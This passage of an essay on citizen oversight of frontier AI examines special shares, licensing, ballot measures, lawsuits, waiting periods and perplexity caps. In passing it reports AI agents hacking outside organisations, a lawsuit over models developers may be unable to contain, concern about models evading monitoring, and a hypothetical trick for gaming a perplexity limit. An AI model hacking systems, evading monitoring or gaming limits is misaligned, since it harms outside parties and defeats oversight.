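Checking a promise is different from deciding what a company should promise. Amodei compares embedded evaluators to the supervisors who work inside banks, but those supervisors represent a regulator that can order a bank to change what it does. Evaluators who think a training run should stop can tell the company and, if their terms allow it, the public. They can estimate how likely a model is to cause harm, but their expertise doesn't entitle them to decide how much risk everyone else should bear. The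 company can also restrict what they publish or end their access. Amodei's November essay proposes requiring embedded evaluators by law, which would take that choice away from companies.

Evaluators could be most useful to the public by triggering deliberation. A company could agree that a standing citizens' panel would meet within a week whenever its evaluators report a broken commitment. The evaluators could also give the panel evidence that the company had not selected.

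### A share for a citizens' body

Anthropic's special shares show that a single share can carry more power than billions of dollars of ordinary stock. Governments have used special shares too. Britain kept one when it privatised Rolls-Royce in 1987, and it helps prevent foreign control of the company. An AI developer could issue a special share to a trust whose trustees must vote as a citizens' panel decides.

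Seats on the board are a simpler option but would give citizens less control. Directors must use their own judgement on the company's behalf, so a citizens' director could not simply follow the panel's instructions, whereas shareholders have much more freedom to vote as they like. A single director would also lose most disputed votes, but would see the board's papers and could question managers.

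The share could carry a veto over a short list of decisions, such as weakening the safety policy, changing the company's public purpose or abolishing the share itself. Suppose a developer wants to drop a promise not to release models above a certain level of risk. It has to give notice, and the panel gets 90 days to consider the change, about as long as a quick deliberative process takes. The promise stands until the panel agrees to drop it. The company can still tighten its rules or shut down a model within minutes.

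This arrangement makes the slowness of deliberation much less harmful, because the more cautious rule applies while people deliberate. But the delay would do harm if the old rule were a mistake. For example, it could keep a useful medical model off the market for three months while a rival without such a share released one. A veto also wouldn't help in an emergency that the rules don't cover, or stop a company from taking a risk that its policy doesn't mention.

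### Whether companies can take it back

The main objection to all these devices is that directors and investors can take back what they grant. The table shows who would have to agree.

| Device | What triggers it | Who can enforce it | Who can undo it | How fast it works |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety policy | A test result | The company itself | The company's board | Hours or days |
| Public benefit status | Any board decision | Shareholders with a large enough stake | The board and a majority of votes | Months or years, through a lawsuit |
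| Long-Term Benefit Trust | Trustees' objections to how directors act | The trustees, by replacing directors | Founders and employees together, on Mowshowitz's reading | Days, if the trustees are willing |
| OpenAI Foundation | A safety decision or a change in governance | The safety committee and two attorneys general | OpenAI, if the attorneys general accept new terms | Days for the committee, months for the courts |
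| Oversight Board | An appeal or a referral | The board, mainly through publicity | Meta, by ending its funding once existing money runs out | 2 to 90 days |
| Embedded evaluators | Continuous access | The company, unless a contract or law requires access | The company | Days |
| Citizens' share (proposed) | A plan to weaken a listed rule | The trust that holds the share, in court | Nobody without the panel's consent | Up to 90 days, with the old rule in force |

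Recent history supports the objection. Anthropic withdrew its pledge to pause, and Meta changed its speech rules without involving its Oversight Board. Even complete legal control may not be enough. OpenAI's non-profit board had the legal authority to dismiss Sam Altman in 2023, but it reversed its decision under pressure from investors and staff. A citizens' body would face the same pressure if using its veto could ruin the company.

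However, companies can make promises that they cannot revoke alone. A trust can be irrevocable, and neither party to a contract can rewrite it alone. Since August 2024, Delaware law has explicitly allowed a company to agree with shareholders not to take specified actions without their approval. AI companies accept similar limits when they need money. Zinner notes that Anthropic's suppliers hold shares with no general vote, but have contracts that govern when Anthropic can draw on their financing and what happens if it doesn't pay its rent. A company could sign a similar contract with a public body and lose a large deposit if it broke a safety commitment.

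The deposit would have to be very large. Zinner reports that about $70.7 billion of Anthropic's commitments, mostly for computing, fall due in the year after September 2026. That is slightly more than a year's revenue at the third-quarter level of $17.0 billion that Vonk gives. A company with bills of that size might rather forfeit a deposit than stop selling its best model, so a court order to keep the promise would be more useful than the deposit.

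Someone outside the company also needs the right to ask for that order. Anthropic's trust agreement lets the company and some groups of long-standing shareholders enforce it, but it isn't known to give that right to the public, whom the trust is meant to benefit. Delaware law lets the founders of a purpose trust name its enforcers, so Anthropic could have named a citizens' body. The body would need its own money for lawyers, and evidence from people such as embedded evaluators.

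These protections address the concern that a company will quietly withdraw its promise, but they don't give it a reason to make one. OpenAI accepted outside enforcement when it needed two attorneys general not to block its restructuring. Anthropic raised more than $100 billion in November 2026 without giving the public a role in choosing its trustees.

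## Ways to bind developers through public law

A law can bind a developer that has made no commitments, but only if a provision gives the public's judgement legal effect, for example by requiring a regulator to refuse a licence. Governments have tried several such provisions in other fields. To compare them, suppose a developer announces on 1 March 2027 that it will release a new model on 1 May.

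### A duty to answer

German-speaking Belgium, a region of about 80,000 people with its own parliament, has had a permanent system of citizens' assemblies since 2019. A council of 24 citizens, who serve for 18 months, chooses the subjects and follows up on the results. It convenes an assembly of 25 to 50 people, drawn by lot, for each subject. Members of parliament and the responsible minister must discuss the recommendations with the assembly in public and give reasons for rejecting any. The council has convened roughly one assembly a year, on subjects such as housing, digital skills and working conditions in care.

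Paris goes further by letting a permanent assembly of 100 residents, set up in 2021, draft bills for the elected council. In July 2024 the council passed the first one, which contained 20 measures on homelessness. The councillors kept the final authority because they could have voted it down.

Standing bodies like these don't need a new mandate for each subject, but the duty to answer their recommendations falls on politicians. A legislature could extend that duty to developers, for instance by giving them 60 days to reply, the deadline Meta accepts for answering its Oversight Board. Even then, the developer could release its model on 1 May and respond afterwards.

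### A licence with limits set by the public

Under a licensing law, a developer may not release a model until a regulator approves it. American drug companies already work this way. The Food and Drug Administration aims to decide on most new drugs within ten months of accepting an application, or six for urgent ones. A citizens' body could not examine every AI model. It could, however, finish the slow work of deciding how much risk is acceptable before a developer applies, and leave the regulator to measure each model's risk.

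Britain has tried something similar for medical treatments. In 2002 the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE), which advises on what the health service in England should fund, set up a Citizens Council of 30 members of the public. NICE asked it about values, such as whether a patient's age should count, and left the clinical evidence to specialists. In 2006 most members wanted NICE to give extra weight to saving people in immediate danger of death, but NICE declined. A licensing law could prevent this by requiring the regulator to apply the citizens' limits.

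Some limits would be fairly easy to test. Suppose the citizens decide that at most one in 10,000 attempts to get a model's help with a biological weapon may succeed. If the regulator makes *n* independent attempts and all of them fail, it can be 95% confident that the true success rate is below *p* when

$$(1-p)^n \le 0.05, \quad\text{or roughly}\quad n \ge \frac{3}{p}$$

Showing that a model meets a limit of one successful attack in 10,000 takes about 30,000 test attacks, all of which must fail. Software could run them in days, though real attackers might use methods that the testers never tried. A limit on the chance of losing control of a model is much harder to apply, because nobody can repeat the event and count. The regulator would have to rely on expert opinion.

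Parts of this system exist or have influential support. The EU's AI Act lets the European Commission require a company to restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose model, and Amodei wants the American government to be able to block a release. Neither the Act nor Amodei's proposal gives citizens a role in setting the limits.

### Ballot initiatives in 2026

In about half of American states, citizens can write a law or constitutional amendment and put it to a vote. California has allowed this since 1911, and if two conflicting measures pass, the one with the larger majority becomes law (Carnegie Endowment, 2025). Californians filed five proposals on AI in late 2025. According to Ballotpedia's *Five ballot initiatives filed in California to regulate artificial intelligence*, they could become the first AI initiatives decided by US voters.

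Two proposed California ballot initiatives would have created new AI regulators, but neither reached the ballot. One would have set up an independent body with regulatory powers, according to Ballotpedia's *California Establish AI Safety Commission Initiative (2026)*. The other is described in Ballotpedia's *California Establish Public Benefit AI Accountability Commission Initiative (2026)*. A separate proposal to regulate certain large AI companies got permission to collect signatures on 4 February 2026, according to the California Secretary of State's *Proposed Initiative Enters Circulation* (2026). That left less than five months before the 25 June deadline for qualifying.

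Companies can also help write initiatives. OpenAI and Common Sense Media, a children's advocacy group, had backed competing measures on chatbots and children. In January they agreed on a single text, which Common Sense Media (2026) called the most comprehensive youth AI safety effort in the nation. LAist reports that the measure needed 546,651 valid signatures, and that the legislature could later change it only with a two-thirds vote. One critic worried that lawmakers could not respond to new dangers within a year or two. This is a strong reason to keep technical thresholds out of initiatives and to use initiatives for lasting judgements, such as who may block a release.

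Sponsors of ballot measures often make deals before the deadline. In California, Ballotpedia counted six measures that sponsors withdrew in 2026 after reaching agreements, leaving 14 on the November ballot. Nationally, voters considered 146 statewide measures. *Where voters stand on state ballot measures* (Treisman, 2026) mentions abortion, guns, wealth taxes and several other subjects in its summary of them, but not AI.

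Local votes on data centres went much further. *Voters favored limiting data center development* (Bonatesta, 2026) reports that voters favoured limits in 40 of 41 contests on 3 November. They approved five full bans, 12 partial bans and three six-month moratoriums, among other measures. Nine of the 40 results were non-binding. A developer that is refused a data centre in one town can usually train its model somewhere else.

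Two of the local measures require a public vote on projects above a set size. In Janesville, Wisconsin, a proposed data centre now needs voters' approval if it costs more than $450 million. In Grove City, Ohio, so does any development that uses more than 50 acres of land, 20 megawatts of power or 500,000 gallons of water a day. Because the project's size triggers the vote, nobody has to persuade the developer or the council to consult the public. A state could also require a vote on the largest training runs, with a threshold based on electricity use, which is easier to measure than danger.

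Initiatives take a long time to reach a vote. The first of the Californian proposals, filed on 22 October 2025, would have waited 377 days, and the next regular ballot for initiatives is in November 2028. Initiatives also require no deliberation. Oregon has partly solved that problem since 2010 by having a small panel of voters study a measure for several days and write a page for the official voters' pamphlet. The panel works during the campaign, so it doesn't delay the vote.

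### Referendums

A parliament can also put a question to voters itself, as Ireland's did on abortion. The closest precedent for stopping a finished technology is Austria's referendum on the Zwentendorf nuclear power station, which was built and ready to start when the government called the vote. On 5 November 1978, 50.5% voted against starting it. Parliament banned nuclear power the next month, and the plant never ran.

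A trained but unreleased model resembles that plant in some ways, since the developer has spent most of the money and the public has not yet been exposed to the risk. But the reactor stayed off while Austrians campaigned. During a similar campaign over a model, the developer could still use it internally, or thieves could copy it, unless a law also covered those risks.

Swiss citizens can force a referendum on a new federal law by collecting 50,000 signatures within 100 days, and the law normally doesn't take effect until the result is known. A similar right could keep a safety law in place while voters decided whether to let parliament weaken it. The United States, which has the most frontier developers, has no national referendum, so this option isn't available there at the federal level.

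### The November lawsuit

Courts can bind a company without consulting the public. On 12 November 2026, four non-profits, including Public Citizen, sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco. They want a judge to stop the companies from developing or deploying new models (Swenson, 2026, *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models*).

The suit relies on California's law against unfair competition, which covers unlawful and unfair business practices. Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026) lists the five practices that the complaint calls unlawful:

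- recursive self-improvement
- work towards artificial general intelligence or superintelligence
- releasing advanced models that could cause a catastrophe
- releasing models that break into other people's computers
- releasing models that their developers may be unable to contain

The complaint also calls the companies' conduct a public nuisance and quotes their own leaders. Amodei, for example, has put the chance that AI's future goes "really, really badly" at about one in four.

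The plaintiffs must first show that they have the right to sue. A 2004 California ballot initiative requires private plaintiffs under this law to have lost money or property. The non-profits argue that they qualify because they had to divert resources from other work to deal with the threat. The state's supreme court accepted a similar argument from a medical association in 2023, so this part of the case is plausible. It will be harder to persuade a judge that research towards general intelligence is unlawful when no statute bans it.

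Going to court can be the fastest way to bind developers or among the slowest. Judges can issue temporary orders within days. But Florida asked a judge in September to bar OpenAI from developing new models without outside oversight, and the motion was still pending in mid-November, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026). Orders can also fail on appeal. In 2021, two years after campaigners sued, a Dutch court ordered Shell to cut its net carbon emissions by 45% by 2030. An appeal court overturned the order in 2024.

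The lack of deliberation matters most when a case depends on values. The eight states that sued OpenAI in October want a court to bar it from developing self-improving models unless it can ensure they are aligned with human values. A single judge would have to decide whose values count and how sure the company must be, after hearing only from the parties and their experts. In a settlement, the states could drop that demand if OpenAI accepted a court-enforced duty to put such questions to a citizens' panel and follow its answer.

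### Co-governance

*Co-Governance and the Future of AI Regulation* describes a broader approach in which citizens and officials regulate together. Citizens hold part of the decision-making authority, help set the agenda, and meet regularly for months or years. A single citizens' jury would not qualify. Neither would a ballot initiative, because voters don't share the decision with officials or deliberate together first.

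The chapter's best precedent is participatory budgeting in Porto Alegre, Brazil. Each year more than 14,000 residents, about 1% of the city, met in neighbourhoods and then in 16 regional and five thematic assemblies to allocate over a tenth of the budget. The local legislature approved their choices, and the residents checked how officials carried them out. The chapter's other examples give participants less power. In Kentucky, a community liaison helped flood victims get larger rebuilding grants, and in England, partnership boards give several groups some voice in care for the elderly.

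For AI, the chapter suggests citizens' assemblies, local liaisons, panels that examine ballot options and something like American agencies' comment periods. It doesn't recommend one over the others or name a decision that citizens could block. Sharing a budget is also easier than sharing control of an AI release, because the city already owned the money, while a government has no control over a release until a statute grants it.

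The chapter presents the 2024 American consultation on open AI models as part of a pattern that co-governance would extend. The consultation gave commenters no authority and no control of the agenda, and Aaronson and Moreno found no documented effect. A law that copied it would bind nobody. Legislators might instead follow Porto Alegre and give a standing assembly the right to write a share of the licensing rules each year, subject to the legislature's approval.

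### A council that chooses AI constitutions

Frazier (2026), in *Earning a Social License for Transformative AI*, is more specific. Frazier, a law scholar at the University of Texas, proposes a People's AI Constitution Council of 100 Americans, chosen at random to represent the country. It would work as follows:

1. Members spend three months learning about AI before their two-year terms begin. Experts from government and industry prepare the material.
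2. Developers, universities and non-profits submit constitutions for AI models. Members of the public can submit one too if they gather 100,000 electronic signatures.
3. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a federal agency, analyses the submissions and tests how models trained on each one perform.
4. The Council selects three, which stay in place for two years. If new capabilities make one inadequate, CAISI can reconvene the Council and suggest amendments.
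5. Federal agencies may buy only models whose developers have adopted one of the three.

The Council saves time by selecting texts instead of drafting them, and its members avoid a very technical job. But this also lets developers shape the choice. All three winning texts could come from the companies' own submissions, in which case the Council would mostly be approving rules that already existed.

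Conditions on federal purchasing are a realistic legal tool. In July 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies to buy only language models that met his administration's standards of truthfulness and ideological neutrality, so the government already uses purchasing to influence what models say. Developers could refuse to meet such conditions, but Frazier expects few to give up lucrative business and thinks private customers would come to prefer the same standard. But the largest developers may not need the money. In 2025 the Pentagon awarded several of them contracts worth up to $200 million each, about one day of Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026. Federal spending on AI may have grown a lot since then, but it would have to be far larger to make refusal costly.

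### What each route could stop

The table shows how each route would apply to the model due on 1 May. Only a licence or a court order could guarantee stopping it that day.

| Route | Legal hook | Time needed | What it could stop, and when |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duty to answer | A statute | Months for an assembly, then the reply | Nothing |
| Licence with public limits | A ban on unlicensed release | Perhaps years to pass; then days to months per model | The release, on 1 May, if the law is already in force |
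| Californian initiative | A state law passed by voters | About a year from filing to vote | Releases from December 2028 |
| Referendum | A parliament's decision to hold one | Months | The release, if another law delays it until the vote |
| Lawsuit | Existing law | Days to years | Development or release, from the day a judge orders it |
| Co-governance | A statute that nobody has drafted | Unknown | Nothing, unless the statute adds a veto |
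| Constitution Council | Federal purchasing rules | Three months of briefing, then the selection | Federal purchases from 1 May, if the Council has already chosen |

### Whether a lottery gives anyone a mandate

The political philosopher Cristina Lafont argues in *Democracy without Shortcuts* (2020) that people chosen by lot have no right to decide for everyone else. Her most original argument is that the better their deliberation works, the less they resemble the public. They resemble it when they arrive, but by the end they have learned a great deal and some have changed their minds, so their conclusions may differ from what most people think. Everyone else would have to obey without having heard the reasons or being able to vote the members out, which Lafont calls blind deference. She would use citizens' assemblies to challenge officials and start public debates, and leave the decisions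 to institutions that citizens can control.

Landemore replies in *Open Democracy* (2020) that elected government also requires people to defer. Most citizens never take part in parliamentary debates, and many voted for someone who lost. Unlike elections, a lottery gives everyone an equal chance of serving, and voters can authorise the system in advance. Deference need not be blind if the assembly works in public and takes suggestions from outsiders, and if voters can reject its decisions in a referendum.

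Landemore is right that Lafont's objection also applies to parliaments, though with less force, because politicians who want to be re-elected have a reason to listen to the public that assembly members lack. Referendums would give the public back some control, but only over the few decisions that anyone has the time and money to contest.

When an assembly doesn't make decisions about frontier AI, a company's staff usually does, and the public neither elected those staff nor drew them by lot. Under Lafont's argument, they have no better claim to decide than an assembly has. The argument does count against letting 100 citizens block a particular model on their own authority. It counts much less against a risk limit that an assembly recommends and a parliament adopts, because voters can punish the parliament. The parliamentary vote could add months, but the delay matters little if the vote happens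 before any developer applies for a licence.

### Laboratories in other countries

A national mandate does not bind laboratories in other countries. Austria's voters stopped their own reactor from operating, but in 2000 the Czech Republic started a nuclear plant at Temelín, near the border, despite Austrian protests. Patel and Wilson (2025), in *Could a Global Citizens’ Assembly Rebalance the Nationalist AI Arms Race?*, argue that power over AI lies at the global level, beyond the reach of national rules.

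California can regulate several of the leading developers because they are headquartered there. A government with no leading developers in its territory can still block foreign companies from selling to its people, as the EU can under its AI Act. But blocking sales doesn't stop a developer from training a model, using it internally or publishing it for download elsewhere. Bot Mutiny notes that the EU's AI Office asked OpenAI and Anthropic for information after their agents hacked outside organisations, and that legal experts disagree about whether the Act applies.

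The United Nations held its first Global Dialogue on AI Governance in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published* reports more than 3,000 participants, including delegations from 163 countries. The meeting produced no rules, but its chairs published a summary of what they saw as "emerging convergence", in the words of the UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance*.

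Campaigners used the occasion to launch a Citizens' Track. Connected by Data's *How can the voices of affected communities be placed more central* (2026) describes it as an interface between the UN's talks and citizens' deliberations already held around the world. Davies's *A Citizens Track on AI Governance* calls for a commitment to build public participation into the structure of AI governance. The UN has not given the track any formal power. According to its website, the track is a campaign with an interim secretariat and was still designing a toolkit for community assemblies in September. The next Dialogue is in New York in 2027. Even if the track wins a permanent place there, its assemblies would advise a meeting that cannot bind governments, let alone developers.

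Britain's proposal has more political weight behind it. The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) sets out Andy Burnham's plan for a "Manchester Compact", which Britain hopes to agree during its presidency of the G20 group of large economies in 2027. The compact would rest on four principles:

- AI does what people want, and they can tell when it goes wrong and step in.
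- Developers tell governments and the public about risks and report incidents quickly.
- Independent experts can check how developers manage the risks.
- The public can be confident that AI is a force for good.

Under this plan, the public would receive information but make no decisions. Burnham wants "elected governments serving the public" to shape AI, which at least answers Lafont's worry about accountability.

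A G20 agreement becomes law in a country only when that country passes legislation. In October 2021, G20 leaders endorsed a minimum tax of 15% on large companies. Britain and much of the EU began applying it in 2024, but the United States never adopted it, and in 2025 the other G7 countries agreed to exempt American companies. An AI compact could easily be adopted just as unevenly. Krasodomski (2026) argues in *How the UK should push for safer AI* that such a compact needs both the United States and China.

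Britain also plans to seek international agreement before introducing its own AI law, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026). Waiting may avoid driving developers abroad, but it delays the one step Burnham's government could take alone, which is to pass a law that could bind Google DeepMind's laboratory in London. A compact agreed in 2027 would not bind any laboratory until a national parliament acted on it.

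## Slowing AI development to make time for deliberation

A public body that can't work any faster could still keep up if AI developers slowed down. Since September 2026, the heads of several leading AI companies have said that developers should slow down.

Pacing means deliberately limiting how fast AI capabilities advance without halting development. A pause stops an activity, such as training models above a certain size, for a set time or until a condition is met. A ban forbids the activity with no end date. Actual plans often combine these measures. Anthropic calls its approach pacing, but it includes a pause of at least six weeks in one kind of training.

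### From a pause to pacing

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the dangers of powerful technology, published an open letter in March 2023, eight days after OpenAI released GPT-4. The letter asked all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. More than 30,000 people signed it, but no leading developer announced a pause.

Amodei wrote in September 2026 that slowing down "made little sense" in 2023, because the models of the time were too weak to teach researchers much about later dangers. He compares studying those models to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. This is a good reason to doubt that a pause would have helped safety research, but the public could still have used the time to deliberate. Six months is about the length of an average deliberative process, and a question such as who may block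 a release didn't depend on what GPT-4 could do.

Buterin described a stronger measure in his 2025 essay on d/acc, as a fallback if making companies liable for harm proved too weak. Governments would cut the world's available computing power by 90% to 99% for a year or two at a critical moment. One way would be to build AI chips that stop working unless three international bodies approve their use every week. The bodies could only approve all the chips or none. A year or two would be enough for two to four deliberations of average length, one after another, but somebody would first have to recognise the critical moment.

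In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence, meaning AI that outperforms people at nearly all mental tasks. The ban would last until there was broad scientific agreement that superintelligence could be developed safely, and "strong public buy-in". Deliberation could take as long as it needed while the ban held. The statement doesn't define buy-in or name anyone to measure it.

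The idea then gained support inside the companies. Fortune (2026) reports on a letter asking the US government to help build a mechanism that could slow frontier AI if needed. Its signatories included Amodei; Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer; and Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist. Both companies endorsed the letter within hours.

### Anthropic's waiting period

Amodei's September essay called for limits on the rate of progress, and a second essay on 30 November proposed specific figures for those limits. The limits target the use of AI to build better AI. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the company's engineers ship eight times as much code per quarter as they did between 2021 and 2025. If each new model starts improving its successor as soon as it is ready, several rounds of improvement could pass before anyone understands the first.

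Anthropic will wait 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier before using it in research on more capable models. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, quotes the exact terms, which describe the wait as an experiment. Amodei, Anthropic's CEO, proposes that the law initially require a wait of 60 to 90 days and let a qualified agency extend it substantially. *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026), a Reuters report in The Straits Times, attributes the difference between the two periods to pressure from investors and competitors.

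Anthropic has also delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. In pretraining, the first stage of training, a model learns to predict a vast amount of text. *Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Amodei considers six weeks "very substantial" when the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. The company will extend the delay if its safety work isn't far enough along by January. Separately, it has stopped the general release of new frontier models until it gets better at detecting misuse, as Eadicicco (2026) reports in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*.

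A waiting period slows research by less than its own length, because researchers carry on with the older model. If they work at speed *a* with the old model and *b* with the new one, a wait of *W* days costs them

$$W\left(1 - \frac{a}{b}\right)$$

days of work at the new speed. Suppose a new model makes research 1.5 times as fast. A 14-day wait then costs just under five days, and a wait of 60 to 90 days costs 20 to 30. The cost recurs with each new model.

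Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, estimates the total effect with a much fuller simulation:

| Measure | Delay to AI that fully automates AI research | Delay to AI that can do nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| 14-day wait after every new model | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |
| 60- to 90-day wait, from January 2027 | About 2 months | 3.5 to 5 months |

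In the same simulation, the six-week training delay postpones dangerous capabilities by only two or three days because Anthropic's other research continues. Lifland thinks this estimate is slightly too low. All these figures are medians with wide uncertainty, and Lifland wants a much longer slowdown. Häggström, a Swedish mathematician who also thinks the offer is far too small, calculates a delay of 84 days by multiplying the 14-day wait by six future models. That assumes research stops completely during each wait, so 84 days is best read as an upper limit for six models. If Lifland is roughly right, even the waiting period proposed for the law would postpone automated AI research by less time than an average deliberation takes.

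### Limits on capability

Another approach is to limit how capable a model may be. In *Does intelligence need a hard cap?*, Newton (2026) found this idea gaining support in early October at The Curve, a conference in Berkeley for people from AI companies, non-profits and government. On 22 November, Pachocki (2026) proposed a measure for such a limit in *Perplexity and Intelligence*.

Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text that it has not seen. If *pᵢ* is the probability the model gave to each word (or piece of a word) that actually came next, then over *N* words

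$$\text{perplexity} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \ln p_i\right)$$

A model that always gives the right word a probability of one in ten has a perplexity of 10, as if it were guessing among ten equally likely words. Better models have lower perplexity.

On 30 November, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, expanded this measure into a broader proposal in the OpenAI post *People must remain in control of the future*. Developers would agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. To pass each limit, a company would have to show it had adequate safeguards, and the limits could loosen as safety methods improved. The first limit would depend on whether people could still monitor what the models were doing. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, notes that the post doesn't specify where the first limit should be, who would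 check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the rules.

Kaplan (2026) replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, welcoming the idea and publishing Anthropic's figures. But he pointed out that perplexity does not measure what a model gains from reinforcement learning after pretraining. The Chinese news report *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (凤凰网, 2026) gives his examples. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had better perplexity than the company's o3 but scored lower on a measure of general capability (137 against 149), so a perplexity limit would have stopped the weaker model first. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, adds that GPT-4o had about the same perplexity as o3 but scored 127.

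Kaplan also fears that the limit would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which he thinks is more likely to produce models that depart from their makers' intentions. He would also track the capability of the finished model, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research.

Companies could also cheat on a limit on pre-training perplexity. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) gives the hypothetical example of an excellent model that never writes the letter Z. The model gives any word with a Z a probability of zero, so its perplexity is infinite and it passes every limit. Auditors would notice this trick, but they would need access to the training data and methods to catch subtler ones.

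These faults weaken the limit but don't make it useless. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov compared freely downloadable models of equal perplexity and found that they improved 52% as fast as the best such models overall. If the same held for frontier developers, a capability that is now a year away would arrive in about 23 months under a strict limit. Ivanov's range of 35% to 75% gives 16 to 34 months. The central figure would add 11 months, enough for one average deliberation and far longer than the waiting periods. But Ivanov doubts that the result would carry over so neatly to frontier developers, and companies that could no longer improve pretraining would put more effort into everything else.

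Larsen and colleagues, who support the limit despite its flaws, warn that researchers would keep finding better training methods while it was in place, and that a company could apply them all at once when it was loosened. A citizens' panel asked whether to loosen the limit would study the models allowed under it, so its judgement could be out of date soon after the first unrestricted model finished training.

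### What fits into 14, 42 and 90 days

The table compares processes described earlier with Anthropic's waiting period, its training delay and the upper figure proposed for the law. Each cell gives the days left for an authority to respond. All the counts assume that someone has already agreed to hold the process and chosen the question.

| Process | Days needed | Left from 14 | Left from 42 | Left from 90 |
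|---|---|---|---|---|
| Online dialogue that drafts a policy, with participants from a survey site | 14 | 0 | 28 | 76 |
| Taiwan's online deliberative poll, from the experts' meeting | 46 | Too long | Too long | 44 |
| Citizens' jury with AI-assisted preparation and all meetings in one week | 63 | Too long | Too long | 27 |
| Citizens' jury with ordinary preparation and meetings on consecutive days | About 90 | Too long | Too long | 0 |
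| Average process | About 200 | Too long | Too long | Too long |

Fourteen days is long enough only for the online dialogue, whose results would arrive just as the period ended. No decision is due then for the results to inform, and Anthropic's researchers can start using the model. A panel that wanted a longer wait would have to persuade the company to reconsider its own rule.

The public had less than six weeks to deliberate, because Anthropic announced its six-week delay on 30 November, after it had begun. The company gave no exact date for the original start, so the public may have lost several days or weeks.

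The waiting period proposed for the law is the most promising of the three because an agency could extend it. A citizens' jury could start when training finished and report nine weeks later on whether the company should have to wait longer. A 90-day waiting period would then leave the agency almost four weeks to decide. If Congress chose 60 days instead, the jury would finish three days after the waiting period ended.

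No company has committed to using any of this time for public deliberation. Constantin reports that Anthropic will spend the training delay protecting the next model from theft and improving its alignment, or how well its behaviour matches what its makers intend. More than 100 staff are moving to safety and security work. These are sensible uses, but none involves the public. Amodei's September essay lists time for public deliberation among the benefits of pacing but does not name anyone to organise it.

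OpenAI's post says society must decide how far superintelligence should exceed human intelligence, but doesn't propose a way to make that decision. In 2023, OpenAI had already written that people around the world should democratically decide the bounds of AI systems, and that it did not yet know how to design a mechanism for this. It has since funded several experiments, but none had binding results.

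### The race as a stag hunt

Within hours of Amodei's September essay, Altman agreed that companies needed to pace the frontier, and Musk replied, "Dario is right." In *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI*, Landemore and Tang (2026) ask why the race continues if its leaders agree. They see a race between companies inside a race between the United States and China, and they compare both to a parable from Jean-Jacques Rousseau.

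Slowing frontier AI development can be compared to a stag hunt. A group of hunters can catch a stag only if everyone holds their position, but each could leave to catch a hare, a smaller but certain meal. If even one hunter leaves, the stag escapes. They all prefer the stag, so a hunter would leave only for fear that another will. The stag represents slower, safer development at the frontier, and the hare represents a temporary lead.

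Suppose two developers must each choose whether to pace or race. The table shows what one of them gets:

| | Rival paces | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Pace | 4 | 0 |
| Race | 3 | 3 |

Let *p* be the developer's confidence that its rival will pace. Racing always pays 3, while pacing pays 4 with probability *p* and nothing otherwise. Pacing is therefore rational only if

$$4p \ge 3, \quad\text{so}\quad p \ge 0.75$$

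If a developer is 70% confident that its rival will pace, the developer will still race, even though both would be better off if both paced. If better information raises its confidence to 80%, it will pace voluntarily.

A coordinated slowdown is harder with more rivals, because a single defector can make it fail. If five rivals decide independently, a developer would have to be about 94% sure that each will slow down to be 75% sure that they all will.

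Landemore and Tang argue that confidence on this scale requires a way to verify what each side is doing and a witness whom every side believes. Anthropic and OpenAI have let in outside evaluators, who could help with verification. But the companies engaged these evaluators and set the risk thresholds they judge against, so a rival government has little reason to rely on them. Landemore and Tang therefore propose a citizens' assembly that represents all of humanity and is independent of developers and governments.

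The argument depends on the numbers in the table. Suppose racing against a rival that paces pays 5 instead of 3, because the winner takes most of the market or gains a lasting military advantage. Racing now pays 5*p* + 3(1 − *p*), or 3 + 2*p*, and pacing is rational only if

$$4p \ge 3 + 2p, \quad\text{so}\quad p \ge 1.5$$

No probability can be that high. Even a developer that is certain its rival will pace does better by racing, which gives it 5 instead of 4. This is a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by defecting whatever the other does, so assurance alone can't solve it.

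A 2-point penalty for racing against a pacing rival would reduce a developer's payoff from 5 to 3 and make the game a stag hunt again. A witness would still be useful for catching offenders. If it caught only half of them, the penalty would have to be 4 points to have the same average effect. But an assembly independent of all governments wouldn't have the power to impose that penalty.

It is hard to tell whether the companies are in a stag hunt or a prisoner's dilemma. Landemore and Tang think a shared slowdown is worth more than a lead that might ruin everyone, including the leader. Someone who thinks catastrophe is unlikely, or who expects the first company to automate AI research to stay ahead permanently, would give racing the higher payoff. The companies' behaviour doesn't settle the question. Anthropic adopted 14 days while recommending at least 60 for everyone, as a company in a stag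 hunt would if it had too little trust in the others, but a company in a prisoner's dilemma might make the same small gesture.

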